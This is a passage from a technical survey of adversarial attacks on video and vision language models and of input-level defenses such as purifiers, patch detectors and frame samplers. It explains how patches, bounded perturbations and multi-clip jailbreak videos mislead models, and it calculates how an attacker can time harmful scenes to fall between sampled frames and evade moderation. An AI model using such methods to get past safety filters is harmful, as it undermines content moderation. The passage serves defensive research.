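| Viewer comments | I3D | 45.0% | 40.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Stylized logo | C3D | 80.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 57.0% |
| Stylized logo | I3D | 76.0% | 42.5% | 42.0% | 59.0% |

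LGS more than halves the success rate of noise squares but helps less against logos. None of the defenses helps I3D much against comments written across the picture. Even without a defense, the comments attack succeeds less often because it rarely makes the model output a specific wrong label. These results are less severe than the near-total failure in the previous study, and they suggest that LGS offers partial protection when the patch looks like noise.

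### Patches and video language models

Patches may be a greater threat to video language models than faint noise. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that delay a model's response by making it write extremely long answers. They argue that pooling over space and time averages out noise spread across the frame, but not a concentrated patch.

In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B, a video language model, answered questions about driving videos. Its answers were normally 2 tokens long and stayed that length under bounded noise. A patch in a fixed corner raised the length to 173 tokens, and a patch in random positions raised it to 104. With 8 sampled frames instead of 16, the fixed patch produced 371 tokens, so sampling fewer frames gave no protection against a patch present in every frame.

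This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the patch replaced pixels while the noise could change them only slightly. Tang and colleagues also offer a second explanation, that the language model itself resists small changes. Their answer lengths also vary, averaging 395 or 487 tokens under attack in other experiments on the same model and dataset. And faint noise can change a video language model's output, as it did in *Protecting Your Video Content*. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that a strong patch worked much better than bounded noise for this attack.

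Tang and colleagues tested no input-level defense. There appears to be no published test of LGS, PAD or SmoothVLM on a video language model under an adversarial patch attack. Zhu and colleagues tried LGS and PAD against hidden content, and neither offered meaningful protection.

One reason to expect this is that an inset picture of violence can match both of the signs PAD uses to detect a patch, so PAD may black it out. SATED would go further and redraw the area as part of the harmless scene. A patch finder could still be useful for moderation if it passed the suspicious region to the model for closer inspection instead of deleting it.

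## Frame sampling and where the defense is placed

A defense for a video classifier usually receives every frame the classifier will use, and those frames are a fraction of a second apart. In a video language model, a sampler first selects the frames, so a defense can run before the sampler, after it or as part of it. The defense's position determines which frames it can clean, how similar neighboring frames are, and how long cleaning takes.

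### How samplers choose frames

Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals and usually includes the first and last frame. Which frames it selects depends only on the length of the video, so changing the picture can't affect the selection. This means uniform sampling takes little compute but is easy to predict.

Similarity-based sampling starts with a denser set of frames and drops near-duplicates. In one version Zhu and colleagues describe, the image encoder CLIP turns each frame into a vector, and the sampler removes frames whose vectors are almost parallel. It might keep a single frame from a minute of a newsreader at a desk but many from a minute of fast cuts. The sampler doesn't use the user's question, so some of the frames it keeps may be irrelevant.

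Prompt-guided sampling scores each candidate frame by how well it matches the question, often with a small vision-language model. A sampler that kept only the highest-scoring frames could take them all from one scene. AKS, the method in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (2025), therefore scores a set of frames by its total relevance plus λ times its coverage of the timeline. With λ = 0, it takes the highest-scoring frames wherever they are. With a very large λ, it divides the video into intervals and takes the best frame from each, which amounts to uniform sampling if every frame has the same score. An adaptive version keeps splitting the video into shorter intervals when the top frames' average score is not much higher than the average for all frames. *AdaRD-key* (2025) instead balances relevance against visual variety, and relies on variety alone when the question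 matches the video poorly.

The last two types of sampler process more of the video than uniform sampling, but they still miss any event that falls between two candidate frames. They also select frames based on pixel values, so a bounded perturbation can change which frames they select, as the PoisonVID attack does.

### How often a short event is sampled

Suppose a sampler divides a 10-minute video into 32 equal intervals and takes the middle frame of each, so the frames are 600/32 = 18.75 seconds apart. A 5-second event includes a sampled frame if it starts in the 5 seconds before that frame. These windows cover 32 × 5 = 160 of the 595 seconds in which the event could start, so a randomly timed event has a 160/595, or about 27%, chance of being sampled. If the 32 frames include the first and last frames of the video, the chance falls to about 25%, because a randomly timed event almost never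 includes either of those two frames.

For K frames, a video of T seconds and an event of L seconds, the probability is

p = K · L / (T − L), up to a maximum of 1

A guarantee requires frames no further apart than the event is long, so K must be at least T/L.

| Length of the event | Chance that 32 frames include it | Frames that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5% | 600 |
| 5 seconds | 27% | 120 |
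| 10 seconds | 54% | 60 |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 30 |

At 49 tokens per frame, 120 frames take 5,880 tokens, compared with 1,568 for 32 frames, and many current models have room for that. Sampling one frame per second, the default for Gemini models, would be enough to include a frame from even the 1-second event. But the model could still answer incorrectly, since some events, such as a fight, may be hard to recognize from a single still.

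These probabilities also assume that the event's timing is independent of the sampler. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows K. With uniform sampling, such an attacker can reduce the 27% to zero by placing the event between sampled frames, because the gaps are almost four times as long as the event. A sampler that takes a random frame from each interval is harder to predict. It catches a 5-second event 25% to 27% of the time wherever the attacker puts it, which is no better than the original odds. Guaranteeing a catch also requires more frames than with uniform sampling. The event must contain a whole interval wherever it is placed, so the intervals can be at most 2.5 seconds long, which takes 240 frames.

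### How many attacked frames reach the model

By contrast, a bounded perturbation works only if the sampler picks the frames that carry it. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by attacking Video-LLaMA, a video language model that samples 8 frames, with full knowledge of the model. They varied the share of each video's frames that they perturbed, and chose those frames by the amount of motion. Attack success is the share of questions that the model answered correctly on the clean video but wrongly on the attacked one.

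| Share of frames perturbed | Perturbed frames among the 8 sampled | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

The middle column is close to what chance would give, since perturbing half the frames puts about half of the sample under attack. Sampling therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker leaves frames unperturbed. An attacker who doesn't know the sampling rule can perturb every frame.

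Most of the 23.1% in the first row probably isn't due to the attack. When Huang and colleagues used perturbations made for three other models in the same way, about 21% of Video-LLaMA's correct answers became wrong, but its overall accuracy hardly moved from 53.8%, so about as many wrong answers must have become right. Almost any small change seems to flip a fifth of the model's answers. If 21% is the baseline, the attack's effect is about 2 percentage points with 1.35 perturbed frames, 20 with 5.87 and 43 with all eight.

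The last two frames account for about half of the effect, so a defense that runs after sampling might remove much of the damage by cleaning only a quarter of the sampled frames. However, the experiment left frames unperturbed from the start and involved no defense. An attacker who expects some frames to be cleaned could prepare a perturbation that depends less on all eight frames being perturbed.

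### Five positions for a defense

The table compares five places where a defense could act.

| Position | What it can repair | What it can damage | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video, before sampling | perturbations in any frame, including those that mislead the sampler | the sampler's choice on ordinary videos | not covered by Zhu and colleagues |
| Each sampled frame | perturbations and patches in the sampled frames | fine detail and consistency between frames | ten image defenses against hidden content |
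| Sampled frames jointly | the same, with help from content the frames share | frames that have little in common | VideoPure on short clips and on 32 widely spaced frames |
| Embeddings or tokens | distortions that remain after encoding | features the language model needs | left open by Zhu and colleagues |
| The sampler | omission | relevance of the selected frames | coverage rules, mostly for accuracy rather than security |

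For uniform sampling, cleaning the whole video is usually a waste. If the defense d treats each frame separately and involves no randomness, the sampled frames come out the same either way:

d(V)_S = d(V_S)

In a 10-minute video at 30 frames per second, a defense placed before the sampler would clean 18,000 frames, and the model would discard 17,968 of them. When the sampler selects frames by their pixels, the order also matters because the selection is π(d(V), q) instead of π(V, q). If the defense removes a perturbation that lowered the ranking of harmful frames, those frames can return to the sample. Cleaning can also make the selection worse. A blur that hides a small object could make the sampler skip the one frame needed to answer the question, and random noise could make near-duplicates look different to a similarity-based sampler.

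A defense that runs before a prompt-guided sampler needs to clean only the candidate frames that the sampler will score, not the whole video. It could also use a fast cleaning method on those candidates and a slower one on the frames that the sampler selects.

Zhu and colleagues applied all eleven defenses after frame sampling. The ten image defenses cleaned each frame separately, while VideoPure processed all 32 sampled frames together.

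A defense inside the model would work on the vision encoder's output instead of on pixels:

y = h(d′(g(V_S)), q)

Here d′ cleans the tokens before the language model receives them. It processes far fewer numbers than a pixel defense and can compare the encoder's output across frames. But it is no longer an input-level defense, it needs access to the model's internals, and a new encoder would probably require a new version. In this formula, d′ also comes after token compression, so it can't recover details that compression discarded. Moving it between the encoder and the compression step would avoid that problem. Zhu and colleagues say that defenses that act on internal features, or that work jointly with sampling, might perform differently from the ones they tested.

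Of the five positions for a defense, only the sampler can deal with content that uniform sampling leaves out. Zhu and colleagues call for samplers that keep safety-relevant segments even when an attacker manipulates the relevance scores. They also suggest a check that detects when sampling has probably dropped something important and sends the video back to be examined again.

A sampler can cover the whole timeline and still miss a harmful scene. If it takes the most relevant frame from each 18.75-second interval, an attacker can lower the scores of a 5-second harmful scene so that the sampler picks a harmless frame from the same interval. This may help explain why PoisonVID can defeat AKS even though AKS includes a coverage term. Zhu and colleagues used only videos on which the attack had worked, so their tests show that AKS is vulnerable but don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

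Choosing some of the frames without regard to relevance would set a low minimum on the chance of sampling a short event. With 16 of 32 frames evenly spaced and the rest prompt-guided, the evenly spaced half catches a randomly timed 5-second event about 13% of the time. *AdaRD-key* might do better because it favors visual variety, and a violent clip in an otherwise calm video looks different from its surroundings. But the method was designed for accuracy, and an attacker could try to perturb the features it uses to measure variety.

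### Why optical flow fails on widely spaced frames

Optical flow gives each pixel an arrow showing where that part of the scene went in the next frame. An estimator finds the arrows by matching small regions of the two frames, so it needs the same surfaces to be visible in both. A person who crosses a 224-pixel-wide frame in 4 seconds moves only about 4 pixels between frames a fifteenth of a second apart, which makes matching easy. If the frames are 18.75 seconds apart, the person will have left the picture well before the second frame, and the camera may have cut to another scene.

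The estimator still returns an arrow for every pixel, because it cannot leave a pixel unmatched. The arrows connect regions that happen to look alike, such as a dark coat in one scene and a dark doorway in the next. VideoPure's optical-flow loss then shifts the second frame along these arrows and favors a version of the clip where the two frames agree. This protects real content in continuous footage, but it can blend unrelated scenes when the frames are widely spaced. If harmful content appears in only one sampled frame, the loss treats it as an inconsistency.

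Zhu and colleagues argue that sparse sampling disables VideoPure before it runs, and that any defense relying on smooth motion has the same limitation. They are right that optical flow between sparsely sampled frames is meaningless, but this probably isn't the main reason VideoPure fails in their tests. When Jiang and colleagues removed the optical-flow loss, it made almost no difference even on continuous clips. Other parts of VideoPure also depend on neighboring frames. It adds the noise predicted for the first frame to all the others, which makes sense when 32 frames show one scene but less so when they show 20 scenes. Its diffusion model was also trained on continuous video.

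VideoPure's final vote is also a problem for a model that answers in free text, because there are no labels to count. Zhu and colleagues describe purifying the 32 frames with flow guidance and passing them to the model, but they don't mention a vote. In the original VideoPure study, accuracy on clean clips was lower without the vote, so the defense may also work less well in Zhu and colleagues' setup.

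Song and colleagues' defense, SECVID, uses optical flow (the motion between frames) only during training, so gaps between frames can't disrupt the finished defense. On the classifier C3D, training with optical flow raised SECVID's average score against the five attack types by 4 points on one dataset and 7 on the other.

### Random draws that differ between frames

Several image defenses are random, and applying them frame by frame creates new random errors in each frame. Suppose two neighboring frames are identical and the defense adds an independent random error with standard deviation s to each pixel value. The difference between the cleaned frames then has a standard deviation of √2 · s at each pixel. With s = 3, a motionless wall flickers by about 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If the defense used the same random numbers for both frames, the errors would cancel in the difference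 and the wall would not flicker.

Random resizing and padding has a more visible effect. If the defense shifts each frame sideways by a random amount between 0 and 20 pixels, the picture jumps by almost 7 pixels on average from one frame to the next. The walking person in the earlier example moves about 4 pixels per frame, so a classifier that relies on motion would receive more false movement than real movement.

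The results for image diffusion models fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues ran two such models on each frame separately, first with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step (DDPM) and then with one that doesn't (DDIM). The table shows accuracy on clean videos.

| Diffusion model | Fresh noise at each step | No fresh noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, frame by frame | 49.5% | 63.4% | +13.9 |
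| Guided Diffusion, frame by frame | 86.1% | 92.1% | +6.0 |
| ModelScope, whole clip | 94.1% | 96.0% | +1.9 |

The model that processes frames together gains least from removing the noise. The two samplers also take different numbers of steps, so flicker may not be the only cause of the difference between them. However, Guided Diffusion was more accurate under a gray-box attack with fresh noise (80%) than without it (68%).

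Using one random draw for the whole clip would keep the frames consistent and still be unpredictable to the attacker. It might even be harder to attack than separate draws for each frame. When a classifier averages its features over 32 frames, independent errors partly cancel, and their combined effect shrinks by a factor of about √32, or 5.7. The effect of a shared draw doesn't average out, so the attacker faces more uncertainty about the final result.

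Flicker matters less for a video language model that receives frames 19 seconds apart. Those frames already differ from each other far more than randomness in the cleaning could make them differ, and they show no smooth motion for flicker to disrupt. As far as consistency is concerned, frame-by-frame cleaning therefore suits sparse frames better than short clips.

### Running times

Song and colleagues measured the average time per video on RTX 4090 graphics cards, using 300 clean videos from each of two datasets. The multiples in the table cover two classifiers and both datasets.

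| Defense | Time per video, C3D on UCF-101 | Multiple of the undefended time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 ms | 1 |
| ComDefend | 12.5 ms | 1.6–3.4 |
| OUDefend | 11.9 ms | 1.8–2.9 |
| SECVID | 13.7 ms | 1.7–4.4 |
| AdvIT, detection only | 434 ms | 41–70 |
| DiffPure | 458 ms | 43–74 |

SECVID also needs training for each dataset, which took about 7.5 hours for UCF-101 and 15 hours for HMDB-51. Building its set of 1,024 stored vectors took roughly another 8 hours.

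The multiples are large partly because the classifiers are fast. DiffPure adds about 0.45 seconds per video here. If a video language model needed 5 seconds to answer a question, the same delay would add only 9%.

Jiang and colleagues report much longer times for a 32-frame clip on a single, older RTX 3090. DiffPure took 37.8 seconds, a DDIM version of it took 3.0, plain DDIM inversion took 5.2 and VideoPure took 8.5. The two studies used different hardware, classifiers and diffusion models, so their times can't be combined.

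The diffusion methods differ in running time mostly because they run the network a different number of times. DiffPure takes 101 denoising steps and the DDIM version takes 6, while DDIM inversion takes 6 steps in each direction, for a total of 12. All three times fit a fixed 0.8 seconds plus about 0.37 seconds per step. VideoPure also takes 12 steps, so its remaining 3.3 seconds presumably go to the two losses, the flow estimates and the extra versions of the clip for the vote.

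These figures allow a rough estimate for a 10-minute video at 30 frames per second, with the frames processed in groups of 32.

| Frames cleaned | Groups of 32 | VideoPure | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled frames | 1 | 8.5 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 120, enough to catch any 5-second event | 4 | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 600, one per second | 19 | 2.7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All 18,000 | 563 | 80 minutes | 5.9 hours |

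Cleaning the whole video with VideoPure takes eight times as long as playing it, so a platform would need eight such cards to clean a single stream in real time, and about 35 with DiffPure. Newer hardware would reduce these numbers, but cleaning the whole video would still take more than 500 times as much computation as cleaning the sample.

Video purifiers can clean the sampled frames quickly, but those frames are too far apart for optical flow. The full video has the continuous motion that VideoPure is designed for, but cleaning it takes over an hour. One compromise would be to clean a few neighboring frames along with each sampled one, then discard the neighbors. With eight frames per group, VideoPure would have to clean 256 frames, which would take about 68 seconds if the time per frame stays the same. It is not yet known whether eight frames are enough for VideoPure to work well.

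Song and colleagues suggest saving time by cleaning only the videos that a quick test marks as suspicious, or a random selection. The first option leaves an attacked video uncleaned whenever the test misses it, and such a test can miss most of them. In their own results, AdvIT flagged at most 31% of attacked videos. The second option leaves every unselected video undefended.

### Checking a frame instead of cleaning it

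A defense can also check a sampled frame for safety before the model processes the video. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model carry out a harmful request it should refuse. Jailbreaks differ from bounded perturbations and hidden content because the attacker wants the model to read the video and act on it.

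Their dataset, MCV SafetyBench, covers 1,460 harmful requests in 13 categories. For each request, the researchers used a video generator to make four two-second clips of different related scenes, then joined them into an eight-second video. In the version they used to test defenses, the request also appears as text at the bottom of the picture. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5, meaning full compliance.

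The defense takes one random frame from the video and asks the same model whether the image is safe. If the model refuses, the system blocks the video. Kang and colleagues compared this filter with two defenses that only add a warning to the prompt: a plain safety prompt and the more elaborate AdaShield. The table shows the attacks' success rates.

| Model | No defense | Safety prompt | AdaShield | Frame filter |
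|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 57.1% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.7% | 50.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average | 67.3% | 52.8% | 29.5% | 17.4% |

The filter reduces the average success rate by 50 percentage points, but its advantage over AdaShield comes mostly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the other three models, the average is 12% with the filter and 15% with AdaShield, though AdaShield does better on InternVL3.5-8B.

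Kang and colleagues attribute the filter's success to models being more cautious with images than with video, and they have good evidence for this. Giving the models the same 32 frames as separate images instead of as a video lowered the attack success rate by 30 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 15 to 19 points on the other three. But unlike the prompts, the filter also asks about safety in a separate step, before the model receives the harmful request. Running the same separate check on the whole video would show how much of the benefit comes from using an image.

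The comparison includes no defense that cleans a frame's pixels, so it doesn't show that checking a frame works better than cleaning it. Kang and colleagues also don't report how often the filter blocks harmless videos.

One frame is enough here because the harmful text is on screen and all four clips relate to the request. But under omission, a random frame from a 10-minute video has a 0.8% chance of falling within a 5-second event, and checking 32 evenly spaced frames raises this only to 27%. The filter seems more promising against suppression, where every frame contains the harmful content. A model may also be able to use more tokens for a single image than for one frame of a long video, which could preserve a small inset that pooling would otherwise erase.

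## Image defenses on vision-language models under small perturbations

Vision-language models have the same basic design as video language models, but they answer questions about still images. Several input-level defenses restore much of the accuracy these models lose to bounded perturbations, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the defense. An attacker who does know can undo part of the benefit. Bounded perturbations also mislead video language models, but researchers have tested hardly any of these defenses on those models.

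### How much damage small perturbations do to video models

Huang and colleagues attacked four video language models without access to any of them. They computed the perturbations on BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about single images, and spread them over the whole video. The table shows attack success on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips. Attack success is again the share of questions the model answered correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward.

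| Largest change per pixel value | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 13.0% | 22.8% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 8.1% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 45.5% | 58.4% |
| VideoChat | 25.7% | 32.1% | 48.3% | 63.1% | 75.2% |
| Video-LLaMA | 26.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% | 74.9% | 84.2% |
| Average | 18.2% | 25.6% | 40.7% | 58.0% | 69.8% |

The attack success rates at the smallest perturbation limits probably overstate the damage, because almost any small alteration flips some answers, as it did with Video-LLaMA. Perturbations that an older method had made for a different video model turned about 15% of correct answers wrong across all four models, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. An attack success rate of 18% at 2/255 may therefore reflect little real harm.

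Perturbations of 16/255 clearly reduced accuracy, from 56% to 27% on average. They also worsened the models' descriptions of the videos, although Huang and colleagues had computed them for question answering. On a scale from 0 to 100, Video-LLaMA's description score fell from 51.6 to 3.7, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's fell from 62.0 to 38.0.

### Adding random noise

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested one of the simplest defenses, which adds random noise to the image before the model processes it. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a still-image model, using AutoPGD at 8/255 against several reference answers in turn. The attack reduced average accuracy on four question sets from 54.6% to 0%, and caption quality from 100.3 to 1.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

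Either Gaussian or uniform noise brought the scores back to about the level of models retrained to resist attacks, with little loss on clean pictures. But the retrained models varied widely, with average caption scores from 7 to more than 40 under the same attack.

The encoder's output helps explain why noise works. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for each attacked picture and its clean original, which is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The attack lowered the similarity to 0.53, and noise raised it to 0.71. A retrained model had a similarity of about 0.95 with or without noise. Noise therefore repairs only part of the damage to the features, but that is often enough for the language model to recover the right answer.

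Further tests by Malik and colleagues support the idea that these perturbations act mainly through the encoder. They built several models with the same language model but different encoders, then tested perturbations made for one model on the others. Perturbations made for the model with the standard encoder, CLIP, reduced its caption score to 2 but left the score at 108 for a model with the retrained encoder AdvXL-H. The reverse test gave a similar result, which suggests that AdvXL-H's robustness is not the only reason. Perturbations made for the AdvXL-H model lowered its score to 44 but left the fragile CLIP model at 112.

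This is encouraging for video, because a video language model also encodes its frames with a network pretrained on images. A defense that repairs the encoder's output for a photograph could do the same for a frame. But the perturbations Huang and colleagues used transfer between models much better than those of Malik and colleagues, so they may depend less on details that noise destroys.

### Moving the picture off the patch grid

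Shifting a picture by a few pixels can weaken an attack more than smoothing the picture does. According to *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026), this is because the encoder cuts the picture into square patches and converts each patch into a token, and attackers tune the perturbation to each pixel's exact position within its patch. In one example on LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels restored the correct answer but a shift of 14 did not. On all three models tested, most shifts helped, but the benefit dropped sharply at one and two patch widths.

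A simplified encoder shows why. Its first layer multiplies the pixel values in a patch by fixed weights W and sums the results, so a perturbation δ changes the token by W · δ. Suppose a patch is a row of four pixels with weights 1, 1, −1, −1, and the attacker repeats the perturbation 2, 2, −2, −2 across the picture.

| Treatment | Perturbation inside each patch | Change in the token |
|---|---|---|
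| None | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 8 |
| Shift by one pixel | −2, 2, 2, −2 | 0 |
| Shift by four pixels, a full patch | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 8 |
| Average each pixel with its two neighbors | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 2.67 |

A shift by a full patch moves the perturbation into the next patch, where it has the same effect. Any other shift misaligns the perturbation with the weights, but in a real patch with 588 values, this rarely cancels the effect completely.

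SmoothShift applies a randomly chosen smoothing filter to each picture, then shifts, rotates or rescales the result by a random amount. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B without a defense scored 48.6% on clean pictures and 10.9% under attack at 4/255. Smoothing alone raised the score under attack to 29.2%, the spatial change alone to 40.4%, and the two together to 42.4%.

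The next table compares SmoothShift with other defenses on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. The attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B were gray-box.

| Defense | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 76.2% | 54.1% | 40.4% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Series of random transformations (BaRT) | 75.3% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 17.6% |
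| Total variation minimization | 76.1% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 14.6% |
| Frequency compression | 74.6% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 55.4% | 46.8% |
| SmoothShift | 75.7% | 71.7% | 69.8% | 61.3% | 46.8% |

Total variation minimization, an image defense from 2017, doubles accuracy at 4/255 and barely lowers it on clean images. This shows that an image defense can also work on a model that answers in text, at least against this kind of attacker. Nearly all of the benefit disappears at 32/255, where the perturbation is too strong for the defense to smooth away.

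Frequency compression matches SmoothShift at 32/255 but damages small text. It lowers clean accuracy on TextVQA by 13 points, from 48.6% to 35.7%, but by less than 2 points on general questions.

SmoothShift also works on newer models. The table shows TextVQA accuracy, with attacks at 4/255.

| Model | No attack, no defense | No attack, SmoothShift | Attack, no defense | Attack, total variation | Attack, SmoothShift |
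|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% | 45.8% | 10.9% | 33.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% | 66.9% | 4.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% | 74.9% | 18.3% | 52.9% | 67.2% |

These attackers calculated gradients through the target model, so a perturbation of 2/255 was enough to halve LLaVA's accuracy on general questions. The attack on video models had no such access and needed a larger perturbation. The columns for 16/255 and 32/255 may be more relevant for defending video models, but the comparison is still rough. Chen and colleagues attribute SmoothShift's success to how finely the perturbation is tuned, and a perturbation made to work on unfamiliar models may be less finely tuned.

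SmoothShift would add little computation on video because it needs no extra network or model runs. Applying the same random shift to every frame would keep the frames consistent.

### Diffusion purifiers at full resolution

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compared JPEG compression with three diffusion purifiers on Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process photographs at their original resolution. All three add and remove noise as DiffPure does, but they choose the amount of noise differently:

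- Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise where the vision encoder responds most strongly and less elsewhere. The version tested here, DC-4, runs the diffusion network only four times.
- SSNI estimates how much noise each part of the picture needs.
- DiffCAP adds noise until the picture's features meet a stopping rule.

The researchers used perturbations of at most 8/255 to attack 126 TextVQA photographs that the undefended model handled well. They scored each defense on the most damaging of several gray-box perturbations.

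| Defense | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 47.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 51.9% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 60.6% |
| SSNI | 84.7% |
| DC-4 | 87.6% |

How well JPEG works as a defense depends on how much compression the attacker expects. At quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when the researchers added a perturbation designed for qualities down to 10. This attacker didn't need to know that the model's owner used JPEG as a defense. Attackers who target video might well prepare for compression anyway, because they can expect platforms to compress uploaded videos.

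Resolution affected clean accuracy more than the choice of purifier did. Diffusion models often work on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrank every input to that size. With DC, this lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA photographs by 35.7 points, because small text became unreadable. Purifying the photographs in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points. Tests on video classifiers could easily miss this problem. The clips in the study by Jiang and colleagues measured only 224 by 224 pixels, and recognizing an action rarely requires reading text.

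The loss of 4.0 points also depends on voting, in which the system purifies the photograph 20 times, answers the question for each copy and returns the most common answer. The purifier's output varies from run to run, and a single run of DC-4 loses about 11 points on average. One run takes 1.4 seconds on an H100 graphics card. For 32 frames of similar size, purification alone would take 45 seconds with one run per frame and 15 minutes with 20.

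### Comparing copies and learning from attacks

VALD avoids most of this work by checking first whether a picture seems to need a defense. Kadvil and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, make ten cropped copies of the picture and compare their features with those of the original. The picture x counts as clean if

(1/K) · Σ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))) ≥ τ

Here z(x) is the encoder's output, Tₖ(x) is the k-th of K copies, and sim measures how similar two outputs are. Cropping tends to change the features of an attacked picture more than those of a clean one. Kadvil and Tal set the threshold τ so that 95% of clean pictures pass, and they report that no attacked picture passed.

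If a picture fails the first check, the model describes the original and all ten copies. A second check compares the descriptions, and if they disagree, a separate language model merges them into one answer. Merging the descriptions goes beyond an input-level defense, as does the voting in SmoothVLM.

The merging model never receives the image. It keeps details that several descriptions share and drops those that appear only once, which can remove true details along with false ones. In an example from the paper, five descriptions mention a stop sign and one of them also mentions parked cars. The cars count as a likely error, even though they may be outside the other crops.

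Applying the first check to every frame would remove most of its advantage, because a 5% error rate per frame can cause a false alarm in most clips, as with SATED. Averaging over the clip and setting the threshold on clean videos would be more practical.

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, train a purifier on examples of attacks. They start with InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and teach it to remove adversarial noise. Each training example pairs an attacked picture x_a with its clean original, and training minimizes the average of

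‖ε − U(z_t, t, E(x_a), c)‖²

In this formula, z_t is a compressed version of the clean picture with random noise ε added, and t is the noise level. The network U estimates the noise using the instruction c and the encoded attacked picture E(x_a). U thus learns to produce the clean picture guided by the attacked one, whereas DiffPure learns only from ordinary pictures.

The purifier depends on its training data, so an unfamiliar attack may leave a pattern that it hasn't learned to remove. CoDefend also places a protective sentence, written by a second language model, before the user's question. Results from Malik and colleagues suggest that wording alone gives little protection. When they warned LLaVA about possible perturbations or put random text before the prompt, accuracy under their strong attack barely improved.

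CoDefend is built on Stable Diffusion, which is another reason for caution about using it on video. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, purifying each frame with an ordinary version of Stable Diffusion halved accuracy on clean clips. CoDefend's training on pairs of attacked and clean pictures may reduce that loss, but checking this would require comparing accuracy on purified clean frames with accuracy on the originals.

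### When the attacker knows about the defense

The noise defense, SmoothShift and the diffusion purifiers have all been tested against attackers who knew about them. These tests vary in strength, and none fully supports the gray-box scores.

Malik and colleagues averaged each step of the attack over several random draws of noise, and the defense still raised accuracy well above zero. Adding noise doesn't block gradients, so the strength of this test depends mainly on how many draws the attacker averages and how long the attack runs. Malik and colleagues write that the benefit doesn't extend to an attacker who fully knows the defense, and they recommend noise only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

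Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averaged over random settings of SmoothShift. It used exact gradients where possible and an approximation for the one filter that makes hard selections. The attack got around part of the defense, and accuracy generally fell further as the attacker averaged over more settings. Accuracy on TextVQA stayed above the undefended level, but at 4/255 that level is only 10.9%, much lower than the 42.4% accuracy under the gray-box attack.

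SmoothShift's remaining protection may come from the attacker not knowing which shift the defense will use. In a separate test, an attack prepared for one shift worked best when the defense used that same shift, and was usually weaker against any other. A defender who draws a new shift for each video therefore keeps this protection, unless the attacker finds a perturbation that works for most shifts.

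*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* ran the most thorough adaptive test, calculating exact gradients through every step of the diffusion purifiers. The task was to choose the right product from five on a web page. The attacker changed one product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible and far above the limits used elsewhere in this section. The table shows accuracy on 60 pages.

| Purifier | Gray-box attack | Adaptive attack |
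|---|---|---|
| Same noise level everywhere (0.2) | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise in the background | 89.2% | 80.8% |

In the same test, accuracy with JPEG and simple noise fell from about 40% to about 10%. The purifiers end at a much higher accuracy, although two of the three lose about as many points. Extra noise in the background seems to help a great deal against the adaptive attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The researchers didn't check whether a longer attack would lower the 80.8%. When they continued the attack against the purifier with uniform noise on 20 pages, its accuracy fell by another 15 points.

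The adaptive attack was also run at 8/255, but on only ten pages, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Accuracy was 70% for DC-4 and 80% for the purifier with uniform noise. It stayed near those values up to 24/255 and fell to 30% and 35% at 128/255. That fall is a reassuring sign that the attack works, whereas VideoPure's adaptive score didn't drop at all when the attacker could make larger changes.

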